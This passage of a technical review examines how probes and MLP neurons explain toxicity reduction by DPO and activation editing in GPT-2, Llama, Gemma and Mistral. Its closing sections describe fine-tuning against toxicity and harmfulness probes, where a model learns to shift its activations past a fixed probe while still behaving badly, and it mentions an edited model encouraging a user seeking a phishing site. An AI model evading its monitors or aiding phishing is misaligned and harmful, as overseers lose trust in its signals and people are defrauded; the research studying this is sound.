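This is better evidence of reliance than subtracting w at the last layer, because the edit removes only what the MLP layers were adding. Much of GPT-2 medium's toxic output seems to depend on what its later MLP layers add along these two directions. At layer 14, the tokens closest to the first direction are nearly all swear words, and those closest to the second include "damn", "stupid" and "really". The later layers may therefore just be raising the logits of such words directly. Editing layers 1 to 10 made the output more toxic, so the table provides no evidence that the model depends on an earlier representation of toxicity, but the rise in perplexity suggests that this edit also did general damage.

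Leaving out the step that protects the average activation lowered toxicity to 9.9 percent, the lowest score, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Judged on toxicity alone, this result would have looked like the clearest evidence that the model relied on the removed directions.

Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs. With ProFS, toxicity still fell to 28.2 percent, whereas with DPO it rose to 51.4 percent. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference but leaves it along the same line, so the k directions stay almost the same. This makes ProFS robust to labelling errors, but it also means that ProFS removes whatever varies most within the pairs, which here includes a great deal of swearing.

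Uppaal and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They report that ProFS almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO, and that average scores on seven general tests changed by less than one point. To test whether an edit removes more than vocabulary, they gave edited versions of Mistral-7B a few prompts that separate toxic words from toxic intent. One version could still explain the origin of a swear word. When asked for help with a phishing site, another version, edited with more general preference data, began its answer with "You can't", which they count as a refusal. But the rest of that answer told the user they could try and would probably succeed, and the unedited model's answer had also begun with "You can't".

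## Using the probe to explain and guide fine-tuning

Researchers also use w to explain how fine-tuning makes a model less toxic, and sometimes to guide the fine-tuning itself. For the explanations, they sort the model's neurons by their relation to w, so the explanations depend on w being a good measure of toxicity inside the model. The explanations also provide some evidence about whether it is.

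### Value vectors and toxic neurons

An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. For a residual-stream vector x, the layer adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where m_i = f(k_i·x).

The number m_i is the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, f is the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. The keys and values are the same for every text, and only the activations vary. If a value vector points towards the unembedding rows of swear words, a positive activation makes those words more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

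GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons, 4,096 in each layer. Lee and colleagues ranked the neurons' value vectors by cosine similarity with w and took the top 128 as the toxic ones. Several are more specific than w. The tokens closest to w are nearly all swear words, but some of the 128 vectors promote insults without swearing. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

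### How DPO changes the model

For each pair of preferred and rejected continuations, DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let r₊ be the preferred continuation's log probability under the model minus its log probability under the copy, and let r₋ be the same difference for the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)),

where β is 0.1 in these experiments. At the start, r₊ and r₋ are both zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose each continuation has 64 tokens, and training raises the log probability of every preferred token by 0.08 and lowers that of every rejected token by as much. Then r₊ − r₋ is about 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. Many small changes can therefore reduce the loss by more than half.

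Lee and colleagues made 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred text was GPT-2 medium's own continuation of the sentence, and the rejected text was a toxic continuation generated with PPLM. Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Yet the toxic neurons' average activations on RealToxicityPrompts fell.

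The proposed explanation is that DPO adds an offset to the residual stream. A neuron's activation depends on k·x, the dot product of its input weights k and the residual-stream vector x, so a change in x can lower the activation even if k stays the same. For example, if k·x drops from 2 to 0.5, GELU lowers the activation from 1.95 to 0.35. At layer 19, the fine-tuned model's residual-stream vectors differed from the original model's in a consistent direction, and fewer of them activated the most toxic neuron.

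The offset builds up from small changes in earlier layers. Most of GPT-2's neurons are inactive on any given text and have slightly negative activations, such as −0.16 when k·x is −1. At that activation, if training changes a neuron's value vector by Δ, its output changes by −0.16Δ. In the layers leading up to layer 19, most value vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, so multiplying these changes by negative activations added to the offset.

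Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights moved so little because DPO discourages departures from the original model. Their training settings alone may explain the small change. With a learning rate of one millionth and about 1,500 updates, their optimiser would have moved a typical weight by at most about 0.0015.

They also restored the toxic behaviour, which fits their view that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them. But a fall in these neurons' activations doesn't establish how much of the drop in toxicity the fall caused.

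### Patching only the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues measured this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run or model. They ran the original model but set the 256 neurons closest to w to their average activations after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. The neurons' share of DPO's effect was therefore

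(0.545 − 0.465)/(0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080/0.335 ≈ 24%.

In the other three models, the share was between 2.5 and 16.5 percent. Yang and colleagues also tried a narrower set: neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens closest to their value vectors. These neurons accounted for even less, from 0.4 to 19.7 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, ablated the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8 percent of the reduction to them.

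Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, trained new Jigsaw probes and got a similar result. Setting the activations of the 500 neurons closest to w to zero lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. They conclude that the remaining neurons can reconstruct toxic content by combining their value vectors. In principle, this must be possible in GPT-2 medium, because 1,024 linearly independent value vectors can be combined to produce any vector in its residual stream. The experiment shows that most of the toxicity remains without the 500 neurons, but it doesn't show how the model still produces it.

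### Sorting every neuron by its movement along w

Yang and colleagues then calculated how far every MLP neuron's contribution to the residual stream had moved along w during DPO:

movement = (m·v after DPO − m·v before DPO)·w/‖w‖.

A negative result means the neuron moved away from toxicity, as measured by w. Between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons did so, and the rest moved towards it.

They divided the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, by whether the value vector points along w or against it and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The original account covered only neurons with value vectors along w and positive activations. But a neuron whose value vector points against w also pushes the residual stream towards toxicity if its activation is negative. Such neurons make up half of those that moved away from toxicity in GPT-2 medium, where 87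 percent of all neurons have negative average activations.

The table gives the toxicity scores after patching different sets of neurons to their averages after DPO.

| Model | No change | DPO | 256 neurons closest to w | All four groups | All neurons that moved towards w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
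| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral. In Llama and Gemma, the reduction was 85 to 94 percent of DPO's. Patching the neurons that had moved towards w raised toxicity in every model. It also multiplied perplexity by about 20 in GPT-2 medium and about 2 in Llama, so some of the text those two models generated may have been garbled. Perplexity hardly changed in Gemma and Mistral.

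The results for Llama show that a neuron's share of the effect can depend on which other neurons are patched. Yang and colleagues patched one group, then added the others in turn. Toxicity fell by 0.008 with the first group, then by a further 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113, although the four groups contributed about equally to the movement along w. One likely reason is that the model always picked the most likely token, so a small change in activations may not affect the output until another is added. If the first group had been patched later, it might have accounted for much more of the drop. Similarly, the 3 percent share for Llama's 256 toxic neurons is their effect when every other neuron is left unchanged.

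The patching itself may also have side effects. Setting a neuron to an average value stops it from responding to the text, and the four groups include more than half of GPT-2 medium's neurons. Log perplexity stayed at 3.08, which is surprising for such a large intervention, while F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170. Perplexity was more sensitive than F1 in the steering tests, so the perplexity figure here may not reflect the whole intervention. A useful control would set the same neurons to their average activations from *before* DPO. Any drop in toxicity would then come from holding the neurons constant rather than from DPO's changes.

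### What the sorting builds in

The method of choosing neurons could also explain why the four groups have such a large effect. Suppose 100,000 neurons each move one unit along w, randomly towards or away from toxicity. The movements nearly cancel, leaving a typical net movement of √100,000, or about 316 units. Patching only the neurons that moved away from toxicity produces a movement of about 50,000 units in that direction. Choosing neurons this way therefore creates a large push against w even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with w.

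The real movements largely cancelled, though they weren't evenly balanced. In Mistral, about 238,000 neurons moved away from w and 220,000 towards it. If they all moved equally far, the four groups would push the residual stream 13 times as far along w as DPO did. The experiment therefore resembles steering against w at every layer. It is good evidence that pushing against w makes the output less toxic, but weaker evidence that DPO works this way.

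The selection also determines how the activations in each group change. If a value vector points along w and barely changes, the neuron's contribution along w can fall only if its activation falls. Yang and colleagues report that activations fell in the groups aligned with w and rose in those aligned against it.

When Yang and colleagues looked at all the neurons without sorting them first, the pattern disappeared. The correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its value vector's alignment with w was between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models. A correlation this small can still matter when hundreds of thousands of contributions add up, but it doesn't fit a simple account in which DPO turns toxic neurons down and their opposites up. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random.

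*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 2,000 neurons most aligned with a toxicity vector and found that the absolute change in activation rose sharply for the most aligned of these. Its own training method produced larger changes than DPO. This is compatible with a correlation near zero, because absolute changes ignore direction and 2,000 neurons are a small part of the model.

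A researcher could test how much w matters by sorting the neurons by their movement along a random direction instead, then patching those that moved one way. Yang and colleagues report no such test. In one version of their editing method, described below, they chose neurons by activation size but still used w to decide whether to raise or lower each one. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, has a related control. It patches 300 neurons that its probe did not select, and counts a selected neuron as a safety neuron only if its effect stands out from the effects of those 300.

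The results support w even without a random direction for comparison. In all four models, patching the neurons that moved away from w lowered toxicity, and patching those that moved towards it raised toxicity. General damage would be unlikely to have opposite effects for two sets of similar size. So w predicts whether changing a neuron will make the output more or less toxic, at least when thousands of neurons change together.

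### Replacing the probe with ten words

Yang and colleagues also developed a way to edit activations without a fine-tuned model. It raises or lowers the activations of a chosen share of neurons by 1 percent so that each neuron contributes less along w. Editing 55 percent of the neurons reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in every model, though F1 also fell.

A 1 percent change can have such a large effect because all the changes are in the same direction along w. If 100,000 neurons each contribute one unit along w with a random sign, their total is typically about 316. Changing each contribution by 0.01 in the same direction shifts that total by 1,000. If the value vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the changes at right angles to w would cancel, and the edit would amount to subtracting a multiple of w after every MLP layer.

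They then repeated the edits without a probe, replacing w with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". The table compares the two methods with 60 percent of the neurons edited.

| Model | Toxicity, no edit | Edit using the probe | Edit using ten words | Ten words' reduction as a share of the probe's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.159 | 0.238 | 80% |
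| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.183 | 0.258 | 76% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.098 | 0.162 | 84% |

The ten-word edit therefore gave most of the benefit of a probe trained on well over 100,000 labelled comments. The probe's remaining advantage could come from what it learned about hostility, or just from covering more swear words. Testing a longer word list would help separate these explanations. In Llama, the ten-word edit did somewhat more damage than the probe, multiplying perplexity by 1.4 rather than 1.2.

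Yang and colleagues regard the result as support for their explanation of DPO, but it is also a reason to doubt that the neuron experiments reveal much about toxicity beyond vocabulary. The same experiments would probably have produced a similar account of DPO without a probe.

### More than one toxicity direction

For GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues also tried several toxicity directions instead of one. They took the 128 value vectors closest to w and used singular value decomposition to find the three perpendicular directions that best summarise them. The closest tokens are swear words for one direction, mild insults for another, and sexual terms for the third.

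Yang and colleagues found that 74.7 percent of the model's value vectors pointed along at least one of the three directions and against at least one other. During DPO, 74.3 percent of neurons moved towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. They concluded that they couldn't use the three directions to divide the neurons into coherent groups, and went back to the single probe.

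Both figures are almost exactly what chance would produce. If each sign were an independent coin toss, all three would agree in two of the eight possible cases, so 75 percent of the vectors would have conflicting signs. This suggests that most neurons' alignment with any toxicity direction is accidental, so the result is not evidence that neurons trade one kind of toxicity off against another. A neuron that looks toxic when sorted by the swearing direction has about an even chance of looking non-toxic when sorted by the sexual one. Sorting by w has the same problem, since the four groups include even neurons that align with it very weakly, and most of the neurons in these groups may have little to do with toxicity.

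Duan and colleagues argue that toxicity occupies a subspace made up of several directions, which the layers share. The main toxic directions they found were sometimes almost identical in neighbouring layers, such as layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium, but differed in others. To build the subspace, they rank candidate directions by how many of their closest tokens appear on a list of bad words. The subspace is more flexible than a single vector, but this method still defines toxicity by vocabulary.

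### Fine-tuning data made with the same probe

Some agreement between w and DPO is built into the training data. Lee and colleagues steered PPLM with their own toxicity probe, so each rejected continuation is a text that PPLM pushed towards a high score on w. They used 50 steps of size 0.4, more and larger steps than Dathathri and colleagues used against toxicity.

If w responded only to swearing, PPLM would fill the rejected texts with swear words and DPO would train the model to avoid them. The model would then measure as less toxic along w, even if it became no less hostile.

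The overlap is most direct in the work of Lee and colleagues, who used one probe to generate the data and to choose the neurons they analysed. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for each of their models, but they used the same 24,576 pairs, and their probes learned from the same Jigsaw labels. The toxicity classifiers still scored the outputs much lower after DPO, so the pairs worked as training data. But the pairs can't provide independent evidence that fine-tuning against toxicity moves a model along w. To get that evidence, researchers would need to run DPO on pairs that people had written or chosen without a probe.

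### One English probe and 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* used the same English pairs to fine-tune multilingual models. In mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent, averaged over 17 languages. In Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2 to 20.1 percent. Llama 3's smaller drop may be due to the training method, which updated less than 2 percent of the parameters in the larger models.

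To explain why the effect carried over, the study trained a probe on mGPT's activations for the English Jigsaw comments. The probe had 94 percent accuracy on comments held out from the training set, but its AUROC on Jigsaw's separate test set was only 0.862. From the 100 value vectors closest to the probe direction w, the study kept the 36 whose neurons had positive average activations after toxic English prompts.

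Many of these vectors promote related words in several languages. For example, one promotes sexual terms in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. A probe trained only on English comments led to neurons that matter in other languages. This is some evidence that w points to more than English vocabulary, although a list of English swear words might have led to the same neurons, because those neurons also promote English words.

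Other vectors among the 36 match toxicity poorly. At least eight have no toxic theme by the study's own labels, including one whose closest tokens are mostly single capital letters. The study labels another vector "sexual content", but its closest tokens are mostly words for women and girls. Jigsaw classifiers similarly misclassify mentions of a group as abuse.

Subtracting a constant from the activations of all 36 neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is compatible with the finding that 256 toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because subtracting a constant from an activation removes a fixed multiple of the value vector from the residual stream at every token. That is a form of steering and can go much further than DPO does. The study attributes DPO's success in other languages to lower activations in these neurons. Their activations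 did fall after DPO, but the study did not include a test that patched them to their post-DPO levels, so their share of the effect in mGPT is unknown.

### Probes as a training signal

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) uses probes to choose the training examples rather than to explain fine-tuning afterwards. Wehner and Fritz worked with a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no alignment training. They prompted it with toxic comments from Civil Comments, averaged the layer-20 activations over each response, and trained probes to predict whether the Detoxify classifier would label the response toxic. The probes were therefore trained on the model's own text and Detoxify's labels, not on the 2017 Wikipedia comments.

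For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred text, and the one with the highest became the rejected text. Before training, 23 percent of responses were toxic. Wehner and Fritz also built pairs from Detoxify's scores for comparison. After training, they tested how well probes could still detect toxicity, using both probes trained before DPO but not used in it and new probes trained afterwards.

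| What chose the pairs | Toxic responses after DPO | AUROC, unused earlier probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts and a single training run. If we treat the responses before and after training as independent samples, a drop from 23 to 14 toxic responses could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.1). The difference between 14 and 11 is even weaker evidence of a real effect. The comparison also favours Detoxify, because it both selected the pairs in that condition and scored the results.

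Wehner and Fritz were surprised that toxicity remained easier to detect after training with probes than after training with Detoxify. They suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features that the probes use. But the model receives no feedback about its activations. The probes only rank texts that the original model has already written, and DPO then makes some of those texts more likely and others less likely. This explains why the model didn't learn to evade the probes, but not why toxicity was harder to detect after training on Detoxify's pairs. That difference may be noise, because if the AUROCs came from the same 100 prompts, the AUROC of 0.770 was calculated from only 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.09.

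The ten probes also show that a probe's accuracy only weakly constrains its direction. Each was trained on a different set of 500 examples, and their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. A Jigsaw probe is trained on far more comments, so its direction is probably more stable.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. This gave the model a more direct way to evade the probe, because training could lower the loss by changing the activations without making the text less toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22 to 38 percent. With the penalty, it rose to 35 percent, a difference of three responses. The single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while new probes reached 0.973. The model may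 have learned to evade that probe slightly, but toxicity was still easy to detect from its activations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied the same problem for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the probe stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the model soon learned to move its activations to the safe side of the boundary while still behaving badly. Its behaviour improved substantially when the probes kept training alongside it. New probes trained afterwards worked about as well as probes on the original model, so a high AUROC doesn't indicate how often a model behaves badly.
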